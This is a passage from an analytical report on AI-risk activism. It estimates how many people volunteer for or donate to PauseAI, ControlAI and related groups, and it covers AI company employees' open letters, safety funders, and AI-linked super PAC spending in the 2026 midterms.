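| Group | People | Share of all 300 marchers | Share of PauseAI's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work behind the scenes more than three hours a month | 20 | 7% | 13% |
| Take part fairly reliably when asked | 100 | 33% | 67% |

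Miller did not say whether the 20 are among the 100. If all 100 came, only about 50 of PauseAI's marchers were from outside its regular circle.

Counting heads understates what the core does, because a marcher gives an afternoon and an organiser gives time every month. Suppose PauseAI UK holds a march every eight months, the gap between those of June 2025 and February 2026, and 150 of its supporters spend three hours at each. That comes to 450 hours. Over the same eight months, 20 volunteers giving three hours a month, the minimum in Miller's estimate, contribute 480. Miller himself spends most of his time on the group, which at 100 hours a month would add 800. The share of the hours that comes from these 21 people is then

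(800 + 480) ÷ (800 + 480 + 450) ≈ 0.74

or about three-quarters. The three hours per marcher and Miller's 100 hours a month are guesses, and the sum leaves out whatever the regulars do between marches. If each of the 100 also gave an hour a month to emails and meetings, the core's share would fall to about half. In that case Miller alone would still put in as many hours between marches as all 100 regulars together.

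Miller wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers, by which he means people who give five hours a month, including events. He imagines 20 of them in each MP's constituency asking for a meeting as a group, although 10,000 people spread over 650 constituencies is only about 15 each. The chapter now has 100 regulars, or one for every six or seven constituencies. He put the chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society at about 20 per cent with his current staff and funding, and 50 per cent with a staff of ten. Even if the number of regulars doubled every seven months, the rate he claimed for protests, reaching 10,000 would take nearly four years.

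### Counts from other groups

Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. They also write that about 200 people a month apply to volunteer across PauseAI's federation, which has more than fifteen national groups and does not include PauseAI US. Neither number measures what Miller estimated, because a member may pay and do nothing else, and many applicants probably never start. An older, undated PauseAI page gives a rough idea of how few people who join go on to volunteer. More than 2,000 people had joined PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, and it had more than 100 volunteers, or about one for every twenty people on the server.

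According to da Rui and Fournes, newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in, though some chapters have room. If they are right, PauseAI needs organizers more than volunteers, but the claim also supports their appeal for funds.

PauseAI US claims to have founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of the organisation's April conference in Washington, puts the number at about 30, with a goal of about 75 by the end of the year. The larger figure may be more recent or include groups that have since folded. In 2025, PauseAI US advertised for volunteers to lead local groups for five to ten hours a week. If each of 30 groups has one leader who works those hours, the leaders together contribute 150 to 300 hours a week, or about four to eight full-time jobs. The organisation has three employees, according to a comment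 by one of them on da Rui and Fournes's post. StopAI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug do not appear to have published comparable counts.

Da Rui and Fournes write that some of PauseAI's early groups folded when the one or two people they depended on got busy or moved away. The French chapter, by contrast, had Maxime Fournes, now PauseAI's chief executive, who worked for the organisation full-time and unpaid for two years and spent most of that time building the chapter.

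### Why a few people do so much

Klandermans wrote that long-term activists carry on because they believe nobody will take their place. The sociologist Pamela Oliver had reported something similar in 1984 in *If You Don't Do It, Nobody Else Will*. She compared active and token members of neighbourhood organisations in Detroit and found that the active ones were more pessimistic about whether their neighbours would help.

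Olson's calculation shows how pessimism can make people act. Suppose an MP will hear about AI risk only if somebody arranges a meeting. A person who values that meeting at B thinks there is a chance q that someone else will arrange it. By doing it themselves they make it certain, so they gain from acting if

(1 − q) × B > c

where c is again the value of what they give up. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that another person will step in stands to gain only 0.05 × B. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent stands to gain 0.9 × B, or 18 times as much.

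People who expect few others to come to a march, however, tend to stay at home. If a movement tells its supporters that it is growing fast, more of them may march, but fewer may feel that they have to do the organising.

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher, gives almost exactly Oliver's reason in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post. He writes that 50 people close to politicians would do far more good than he can, but as far as he can tell, no such people are talking to Australian politicians about AI risk, so he does it himself. This is only one man's explanation. Oliver's finding was a comparison, so testing it on AI would require asking both a chapter's organisers and its occasional marchers how many other people they expect to help.

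We also can't infer from people's pessimism whether they are able to act on it. Brady, Verba and Schlozman (1995), in *Beyond SES*, explain political activity by three resources: time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise. (SES is socioeconomic status, the usual explanation at the time.) Their book *Voice and Equality* adds two conditions, an interest in politics and being asked to take part. It draws on a survey of more than 15,000 Americans and longer interviews with 2,517 of them.

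In The American Prospect, the three report that free time depended on whether people had a job, a working spouse or small children, not on their income. Even so, people in the poorest fifth of families were only half as likely as those in the richest tenth to go to a protest or contact an official. Part of the reason is that people learn to run meetings and write letters at work, in church and in clubs, where others also ask them to get involved in politics, and the rich were three times as likely as the poor to be active in organisations. Income evidently had more effect on whether people took part than on how much they did, since among those who volunteered for a political campaign, the poorest gave four hours a week more than the richest.

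The AI evidence fits the part about skills best. Another co-founder of the Australian chapter, who works in IT automation, commented on the same post that a first email to a politician took about six hours to write. At the first meeting, the politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, and the volunteer left confused and demoralised. The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can come along to a first meeting. Free time and money also matter, since few people can afford to work unpaid for two years, as Fournes did after about ten years in deep learning.

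The evidence on being asked is more mixed. According to Scholars Strategy Network, movements grow as friends, relatives and co-workers ask one another to get involved, which can widen the gap between classes. But the maths teacher joined after reading online posts and having some private discussions, and the 200 people who apply to PauseAI each month approach it themselves. Some of them may have first heard about it from a friend, but no published figure shows how many.

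Having so few people do the work matters more for some tasks than for others. Twenty well-prepared people can brief politicians about as well as two hundred. But the early work of organising a march achieves little by itself, and its value is in making it easy for thousands of others to join. Da Rui and Fournes are relying on this kind of early work. They want an organisation in place before some alarming event brings a rush of people who would otherwise have no group to join.

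### Who turns up

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the age, sex or education of AI protesters. The available descriptions come from people who went to an event and talked to some of the others there.

At the London march in February, a reporter for Transformer met a musician and three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag. Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but named extinction as his main concern. People often brought up data centres and their water use. The marchers who were asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, though it had been in the headlines all week. The march had evidently drawn people who don't keep up with AI news.

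The conference in Washington drew a more committed crowd, since PauseAI US had arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 attendees. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, volunteers young and old came from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. They included a machine-learning engineer and the account's author, who works at Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had never been to a protest.

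Such newcomers seem to be common. Miller writes that a large fraction of PauseAI UK's members had never done grassroots campaigning, and da Rui and Fournes say the same of most of PauseAI's early volunteers. Miller has a reason to emphasise this, because he thinks newcomers make protests more interesting to the media, but the claim is plausible for a movement that began in 2023. Some leaders do have experience, including Holly Elmore in animal welfare and Frieda Lurken in Extinction Rebellion.

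Freedom Summer was different in this respect. The sociologist Doug McAdam, whom da Rui and Fournes cite, found that everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went to Mississippi differed from those who withdrew mainly in having organised before and knowing other participants. But the volunteers risked their lives, and emailing an MP is an easier first step for someone who has never campaigned.

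PauseAI also finds people through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has close ties to AI safety research. Da Rui and Fournes write that in Germany, PauseAI finds leaders for new local groups among its existing volunteers or by approaching effective altruism and AI safety groups. Nobody knows how many members join this way. The closest available figure is Scott Alexander's guess that half the people at San Francisco's July march would come from AI safety circles.

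The people who worry most in polls are a much broader group. In Quinnipiac's March poll, women, Democrats and people who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned. Activists with technical jobs fit the last description, but it is unclear whether women outnumber men on marches. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and many have retired. Under Brady and colleagues' model, this should make them good recruits, but nobody has reported how many have joined.

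### What they came for

Some people who join pause groups are mainly concerned about something other than extinction. The maths teacher in Australia estimates that about half the people who join his chapter are much less interested in extinction than in other AI-related risks or grievances. This is one organiser's impression of one small chapter.

One organiser quoted in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* ran a petition stall. People who saw "AI" on the banner came over to ask whether he was for or against it, and many signed as soon as they heard "anti-AI" or something like it. Their signatures show that they dislike AI, but not that they would support a treaty to stop its development.

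Some people may change their minds once they get involved. Da Rui and Fournes write that, at the assembly after the London march, people who had come because of present-day harms settled on a pause on their own. But they were describing PauseAI's own event, and the reporter from Transformer also heard other ideas. Andy, for example, wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. The Australian chapter says it keeps extinction as its main message to politicians, whatever its members joined for.

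### AI company employees

People who work for AI companies can do things that other campaigners can't, such as refusing to build a system, but they also have more to lose. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in a published letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns in public. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

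Two years later, employees were signing letters in far larger numbers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers one calling for limits on military AI. The signers argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, which "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They meant the letter to show where they stood. In Granovetter's terms, an employee with a threshold of 100 will sign only after learning that 100 colleagues already have.

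The largest such letter appeared on 28 July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees warned that once AI automates AI research, it could advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" that work. A copy of the list of signers that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 names and anonymous entries. The count later reached nearly 1,400, so about four in five had signed by the end of the first day. Most of these early signers must have known about the letter before it came out, and Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had been circulating it. The early signatures are therefore better evidence than PauseAI's applications that people act when colleagues ask them.

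Signing the letter did not necessarily mean dissenting from one's employer. Metz and Ghaffary list Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Google issued only a general statement about developing AI safely. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24 per cent, withheld their names, so some evidently thought signing could harm them.

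The letter's request was also modest. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that strongly supports the letter, thezvi points out that it asks for preparations, not a slowdown now. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore all sign. thezvi also infers that many employees are terrified of what may happen next, but the signatures alone don't show that. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers (6 per cent) left a public comment. One of them, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a much calmer reason for signing, which was to help establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate.

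The action rate depends on how many people could have signed, and no published headcount appears to cover exactly that group. The table therefore shows the rate for three hypothetical totals.

| Eligible employees | Share who signed, if 1,400 did |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% |
| 50,000 | 2.8% |
| 300,000 | 0.5%, or one in 214 |

The smallest total might be roughly right for researchers and engineers working on the most advanced models. The largest would probably include everyone at Google and Meta, even advertising salespeople. Even with the largest total, the employees' signing rate would be about 50 times the rate at which American and British adults wrote to lawmakers through ControlAI (one in 11,000). But the employees were much easier to reach, and many could sign with their employer's approval.

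Resigning over safety is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, and there seems to be no public count of the people who have done it. Such a count would be hard to make because people leave jobs for several reasons at once, and some may have signed agreements not to criticise their former employer, which the 2024 letter asked companies to give up. The number of resignations may also be a poor measure of what they achieve, since one, Jacob Coxon's, got attention in Congress within days.

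Few of the employees who signed in July are likely to join PauseAI US. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, the organisation does not work with AI companies because it thinks the industry can too easily co-opt people who campaign from inside. A PauseAI US employee, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, argued that it is morally wrong to join an AI company, even as a designer or salesperson, if you believe there is a serious chance it will destroy humanity.

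## Who gives money

Giving money takes less time than any other political action, and some people can give far more than others. One donor can give as much as a million people giving a dollar each, while a rich marcher still adds only one person to the crowd. We should therefore expect donations to come from even fewer people than volunteer work does.

Campaign groups such as PauseAI receive very little money. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000. Organisations that do research and policy work on AI safety received roughly $550 million in 2025 alone, according to estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers. Two rival political networks, one of which wanted lighter rules for AI companies, spent at least $117 million on the 2026 midterms.

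### What the campaign groups live on

PauseAI's budget, which excludes PauseAI US, works out to about $200,000 a year, though the group may have raised more than it spent. Da Rui and Fournes say they need $300,000 a year to maintain the executive team and two annual conferences, $1 million to expand as planned, and $3.5 million to start paying for campaigns instead of relying on press coverage. When they wrote, they had enough money to last until October 2026.

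PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to Joseph Miller. PauseAI's international organisation used to pay for all of it, but could promise to do so only until mid-2026. On the funding website Manifund, PauseAI UK reported that it had raised about £13,000 in two months from individual donors and members, and had enough money left for about three months at its lowest level of spending. A year of gifts at that rate would bring in £78,000, more than three-quarters of the chapter's costs. The chapter probably can't sustain that rate, since a group short of money asks its keenest supporters first. The appeal doesn't give the number of donors, so the £13,000 could have come from hundreds of small gifts or a few large ones.

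PauseAI US began with small gifts. Its founder, Holly Elmore, recalls in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, that she could quit her job because donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. The donors were members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, usually a tenth. By November 2024, PauseAI US had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Elmore (2024) wrote in *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore* that the group had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

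Tax filings show only part of this funding. American non-profits have to report the grants they make, and Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from those reports, lists only one grant, of $100,000 in 2024 from Manifold for Charity. That organisation runs Manifund, where PauseAI US had been raising money, so the grant may combine gifts from many people. The profile omits direct gifts from individuals and other grants that Elmore mentions, so the $100,000 is a minimum.

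Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, records a later, larger grant of $200,000 for raising public awareness. This equals a third of what PauseAI spent in its other countries over three years.

ControlAI's income is harder to establish than the budget it wants. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call the organisation underfunded. They want $50 million a year, which would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress, up from about one recently. They estimate that this budget would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and that a budget of $500 million would have roughly a 30 per cent chance.

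These odds are estimates by people asking for the money. If they are right, the first $50 million improves the odds by ten percentage points and the next $450 million by another twenty, so each dollar after the first $50 million achieves, on average, less than a quarter as much.

### Ordinary donors

National polls give no figure for donations related to AI risk. Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, including about their giving, but even exact figures from it would be a poor guide to how much the public gives. Unlike most people who tell Quinnipiac they are worried about AI, its respondents have sought out a movement in which donating is common, and many have pledged a tenth of their income.

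The Future of Life Institute says it has received over 1,500 donations since its founding in 2014, or about 125 a year. Its newsletter has more than 70,000 subscribers. If every donation had come from a different current subscriber, about 2 per cent of subscribers would have given at least once in twelve years. That is a rough upper limit, and the true share is surely lower, since some people give more than once and some donors are not subscribers. By comparison, around 15 per cent of the people on ControlAI's mailing list sent emails, but sending an email costs nothing.

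### Research and policy organisations

Much larger sums go to people who study AI risk or write policy on it, mostly from a few funders. The table lists six of the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $400 million | $1 billion |
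| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Manifund | Donors on its open platform | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the 2025 total (400 ÷ 554), and most of that came from one couple. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. Removing the duplicates would lower the total, so Coefficient's share may be higher.

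In 2026 its share should fall to about 56 per cent of an expected $1.8 billion. That would make the field less dependent on one couple, but the rest also comes from large funders. One of them, the OpenAI Foundation, can give more when OpenAI's value rises, so some AI safety funding would depend on OpenAI's success.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* names everyone who has given $70,000 or more to the institute, which researches the progress of AI. The listed gifts from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 add up to $47.8 million, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026. That gift is about 38 times PauseAI's total budget over three years.

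Protest groups get so little money partly because of how these funders work. Coefficient usually finds organisations through its own research rather than through applications. Elmore points out that many charitable sources exclude political organisations, and PauseAI UK is not a registered charity because of its political work. Some funders may also think protests don't work, or worry about being associated with them. Da Rui and Fournes take the small sums as a sign that funders are neglecting a promising approach, but a sceptical funder would say it had considered the approach and preferred something else.

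### Election money

Both sides of the 2026 election fight over AI relied on large donors. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national regulation. Public First Action, a non-profit with several political committees, wants stricter rules and has fought attempts to override state laws. Their positions overlap, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), because both accept some regulation. Both work through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support.

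NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the totals from shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and its committees |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
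| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

A few people provided nearly all the money in one of these committees. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, reports that Leading the Future's main committee declared $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them. If all of that falls within the period the filing covers, the share from these four people was

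(12.5 + 12.5 + 25) ÷ 50.3 ≈ 0.99

or practically everything. HR NEWS doesn't date the Brockmans' gift, though CNBC lists Greg Brockman among the donors up to the end of 2025. If their money came later, Andreessen and Horowitz alone still provided half. The wider network claimed to have raised $125 million by then. It includes a non-profit arm that can keep its donors' names secret, so nobody can work out the same share for the whole network.

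Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors either. Anthropic made its gift public, but reports differ on the size. CNBC puts it at $20 million, a quarter of the $80 million raised by the end of June 2026. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) says Anthropic provided half of the $80 million. Anthropic may have given more than once, or one of the reports may be wrong. A spokesman for the group says the $20 million can pay only for educating the public about AI policy. But that leaves the group free to spend other donors' money on elections.

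The group's head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google have also given, so some of its donors may resemble the people who signed July's open letter. Without names or amounts, we can't tell how many such donors there are. Neither network's total measures public concern, since AI companies and their investors have their own reasons to spend money on AI policy.

People can also give directly to a candidate's campaign, but federal law limited each donor to $3,500 per election in this cycle. Bores, a New York state lawmaker who had led the push for the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in Manhattan. To match the $15 million that Public First Action's side spent on him, his campaign would have needed about 4,300 people giving the maximum.

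### What the election money bought

Bores lost in June, even though the AI group supporting him outspent the one opposing him by almost two to one. We can't tell from one primary how much the advertising mattered, because voters also had other candidates and issues to consider. The attack on him did cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI's employees, who may have given nothing themselves, objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. That was more than three times what the group had spent on defeating Bores. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

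In November, 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59 per cent of Public First Action's. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. Backing candidates who are sure to win raises a group's success rate without changing who sits in Congress.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both groups also spent mainly on primaries and largely withdrew from the general election. Their article describes a national swing to the Democrats that technology donors' money couldn't stop. In South Carolina, for example, two committees allied with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

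Public First Action supported two winners who had already written AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. They bring expertise that few members of Congress have. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group on the same side, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, and both lost. As in the other races, it is uncertain whether the spending decided the results.

Candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails on AI.

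Leading the Future may not need loyal allies, though. Its spokesman pointed out that regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group that mainly wants to stop or weaken a bill therefore needs far fewer allies than one that wants to pass it, so equal spending would not give the two sides equal power.

### Independence, or one grant away from closing

The argument for relying on a few large donors is that they can free an organisation from having to please everyone else. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a large, unconditional gift to the Future of Life Institute, which uses part of it as an endowment and says this helps guarantee its independence. In 2025 the institute did little fundraising and covered the shortfall from its endowment. An organisation in that position can warn about extinction even if messages about jobs would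 attract more supporters.

But most campaign groups have no endowment, and their donors can stop giving. Da Rui and Fournes want $1 million a year, partly to hire a fundraiser and ensure that PauseAI is never again "one grant away from closing". PauseAI US was in a similar position in 2024. A gap in funding can also leave volunteers without the organisers who support them.

If donors decide independently, a group with many donors is less likely to lose all its income at once than a group with few. Suppose each donor gives the same amount and has an 80 per cent chance of giving again next year. A group with one donor has a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. With n donors, that chance is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16 per cent for four donors, though a group with four still has an 18 per cent chance of losing at least half its income. With a hundred donors, losing half is practically impossible.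 On average, all three groups keep 80 per cent of their income.

Donors to AI safety don't decide independently, however. Miller says some advisers are so influential that somebody will usually fund a project they recommend. Several wealthy donors who listen to the same adviser could therefore behave like a single donor. Many donors' fortunes also come from technology, so a crash in technology shares could cut several budgets at once.

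Large donors can also make a campaign look like a front for somebody else. An investor in one AI company, for example, might pay protesters to target that company's rivals. PauseAI UK says much of the money on offer depends on the donor staying publicly anonymous. It accepts such gifts, but anyone giving more than £10,000 must tell the group where the money comes from and whether they have major financial interests in AI. Its board must also approve any gift of that size. Donors can have good reasons for secrecy, such as a job at an AI company, but Miller finds the arrangement a little embarrassing for a group that wants to make a pause a mainstream demand.

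The case for independence is strongest for research, which can be right even if it is unpopular. It is weaker for a group that exists to show politicians that voters care. A $200,000 grant would not have given PauseAI the public support that the MEP asked for, although it could pay someone to seek that support.

PauseAI France comes closest to being funded by its members. Da Rui and Fournes call it their first self-sustaining chapter. A hundred of its paying members giving €10 a month each would bring in €12,000 a year. That is less than one full-time salary at the French minimum wage, so a chapter with its own paid staff presumably also needs some larger gifts.

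## How organisations recruit people and keep them

About 200 people apply to volunteer for PauseAI every month, according to da Rui and Fournes. Whether they are still campaigning a year later depends partly on what the organisation does with them. No AI risk campaign group appears to have published a retention rate, so the best evidence on keeping people comes from older campaigns on other subjects.

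### Mobilising and organising

Mobilising gets many people to do one thing once, such as send an email, while organising trains members to lead and to recruit others. The political scientist Hahrie Han compared these approaches in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014). She studied two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, and compared local chapters that were good at getting members to act with chapters that were not. She used observation, surveys and field experiments.

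The chapters differed in how they handed out work. Mobilisers asked as many people as they could to take part, made the task easy and let each person decide how much to do. Organisers gave members real responsibilities, usually shared with other members, gave them some say in how to carry them out and coached them. In some chapters a few people, whom Han calls lone wolves, did nearly everything themselves. The most active chapters combined mobilising, which brought in large numbers of people, with organising, which produced people who could run the next campaign.

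Han's comparison can't fully separate the effect of a chapter's method from the effect of who its members are. A chapter with confident, experienced members can more easily hand responsibility to them, and it would probably be more active even if it didn't.

Da Rui and Fournes cite Han to support what they call recursive organising, in which organisers train the next organisers. They see a chapter leader's job as teaching others to do the work, then helping the best of them to lead. PauseAI also mobilises people, through a one-minute email tool that lets them take part just by sending a message.

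### Who went to Mississippi

Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism*, examines the narrower question of why some people who have agreed to take part don't turn up. McAdam used the original application forms to compare 720 people who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew before the summer began. The forms recorded why applicants wanted to go, their earlier activism and the names of people they wanted kept informed about their summer. McAdam checked those names against the other forms to see which applicants had friends who had also applied.

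The people who went belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, as well as having the earlier activism and closer ties already mentioned. Both groups had much the same reasons for wanting to go.

Everyone in McAdam's study had plenty of conviction, since they had all filled in a long form to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi. His comparison therefore doesn't show that conviction is unimportant. It also can't explain why millions of other sympathisers never applied, and weaker conviction may well be part of the reason. For PauseAI, the study is more useful for understanding people who have already applied to volunteer than for understanding the worried public.

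About 75 per cent of the Freedom Summer applicants in McAdam's comparison took part (720 of 959). The same share of registrants turned up to PauseAI's London protest in June 2025, although that was an afternoon outside an office rather than a summer of real danger. The long Freedom Summer application form had presumably already put off most of the less committed people, so they were never counted among the 959.

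Friends can also hold people back from joining. In a footnote, da Rui and Fournes summarise a later paper by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, who found that a tie tends to draw someone in when joining fits how they already see themselves, for instance as a worried parent. People have many ties, and some discourage joining, such as colleagues who find the subject embarrassing, so what matters is the balance between them. Da Rui and Fournes hope that a local group will shift that balance towards joining, because caring about AI risk is normal there.

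### From a video to full-time volunteering

A software developer who commented on da Rui and Fournes's post went from watching a video to volunteering full-time in about two months. He listened to podcasts about advanced AI during 2025, and in January 2026 he came across a recording of a talk that Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture, gave at PauseAI's first training conference. The talk convinced him "to finally get off my ass and do something", and he joined PauseAI's Discord server, where people welcomed him and invited him to online meetings.

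PauseAI invites everyone who signs up to a welcome meeting or a local social event. Volunteers host welcome calls every two weeks and may follow up with a one-to-one call to help a newcomer find something to do. People who want to start immediately can choose from a list of actions. PauseAI sorts its requests by how long they take, from five minutes (sharing posts) through an hour (writing letters or handing out flyers) and five hours (a protest or a meeting with a politician) to five days a week. It also advertises regular roles, such as hosting the welcome calls or editing videos, that take two to five hours a week for about three months.

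In February the developer went to PauseAI's second conference, in Brussels, and for the first time met people in person who shared his worry. He then quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March, organising, posting on social media and contacting people. Another commenter joined in 2025, also went to Brussels and now leads the Spanish chapter.

Although movements recruit mostly through friends and colleagues, the developer joined after watching a video. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Damon Centola, who argues that easy behaviour can spread through a single weak contact, while demanding or controversial behaviour needs encouragement from several trusted people. The developer's account fits that well, since he joined a chat server after watching a stranger's video but gave up his job only after a weekend among people who agreed with him. He is also a very unusual recruit,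 and his account comes from a comment on a fundraising post, where someone who tried a welcome call and never came back would be unlikely to comment.

### What the training conferences led to

PauseAI calls its training conferences PauseCons. The first, in London in June 2025, brought together about 60 volunteers. They trained in advocacy and organising, learned about the technical side of AI governance, handed out flyers and held a protest. The German chapter later gathered the 152 professors' signatures on its public statement. One volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, later initiated and funded the Brussels conference.

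About 80 people from 15 countries came to Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes report that within weeks, some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium, held the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia, and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. The German chapter gained another full-time organiser.

These are substantial results for a weekend, and the kind that organising should produce, because each came from people who went home and started something. But the list covers only successes, and da Rui and Fournes don't report how many of the 80 were still active six months later. People willing to travel across Europe for a conference on AI risk are also likely to start things whether or not they attend. If a future conference has more applicants than places, PauseAI could draw lots for some places and later compare the people who got in with those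 who didn't.

### Starting a local group, and keeping it on message

PauseAI's German chapter has a set method for founding local groups. Once it finds someone willing to lead a group, a full-time volunteer responsible for local groups plans the first event with people in that city, travels there, and helps with flyers and online publicity. After the event, the group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the chapter starts tracking the group's activity in a table of performance measures. The chapter offers meeting topics and actions to groups that want them. Many prefer to try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the successful ones elsewhere.

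The method supports groups at the two points when they are most fragile. A new leader has someone with them if nobody turns up at the start, and the national chapter takes responsibility for keeping the group going if the leader leaves. But the method depends heavily on one person having the time to travel. PauseAI France, which has paid staff, launched ten local groups in about half a year.

PauseAI's international organisation uses a charter to hold its national chapters together. Every chapter adopts the same mission, values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which it can add to but not contradict. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the international team can revoke, and the team is also taking control of the web domains and social media channels the chapters rely on. Chapters pass important press requests to the international team's communications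 director.

Da Rui and Fournes say they need these controls so that the movement can grow quickly without drifting from its aims. But organisers in Han's study kept people by giving them some say over their work. Volunteers who can choose the venue and the flyer but not the message have less say, and some will find that frustrating. Da Rui and Fournes reply that chapters decide almost everything else for themselves. Around twenty people used to shape PauseAI's direction, with different ones at each meeting. A small executive team now runs it, with an advisory council for senior volunteers, so the volunteers who lost influence were the most committed.

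The chapters also learn from one another. A director of PauseAI Australia describes a meeting of national representatives where he suggested creating ethical investment guidelines that would take AI risk into account. Within minutes, a representative from another chapter who had worked on climate warned him that companies could use such a scheme as cover, and gave examples from greenwashing. Newcomers working alone might have taken months to learn this.

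### ControlAI's smaller requests

Transformer calls ControlAI the most professionalised of the activist groups. It is known for polished advertising, including a blimp it flew over the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. ControlAI leaves the lobbying to paid staff and asks much less of most supporters. Besides the email forms, it runs Microcommit, a programme that sends people a few easy tasks each week that should take about five minutes. In Han's terms this is mobilising, except that the same people get a new request every week.

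A person who spends five minutes a week on the weekly programme gives about 4.3 hours a year. A volunteer who leads a local group for five hours a week gives 260 hours a year, as much as 60 people on the programme. But the 60 may be easier to find and much easier to replace when they leave. They can also live in 60 different constituencies, which matters when the task is writing to their own MPs.

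PauseAI US trains volunteers to meet lawmakers themselves. It reports 194 meetings and more than 5,000 calls and emails, or about one meeting for every 26 messages. In ControlAI's British campaign, staff held about one meeting for every 60 emails from subscribers. The figures cover different countries and periods, but the two groups clearly divide the work between staff and supporters differently.

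Da Rui argues in a comment that people lose momentum when they feel they are only being "borrowed" to do favours for something they aren't helping to build. That may be true of people who want to build something, but others are glad to give five minutes and would leave if asked for more. Neither organisation has published the share of its supporters who are still active after six months, which would help settle the question.

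PauseAI and ControlAI cooperate more than their methods suggest. PauseAI announced that its British chapter and ControlAI would host a launch party for Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025, and a leader of PauseAI's German chapter writes that the two groups work closely together to lobby the Bundestag.

### How many stay, and why others leave

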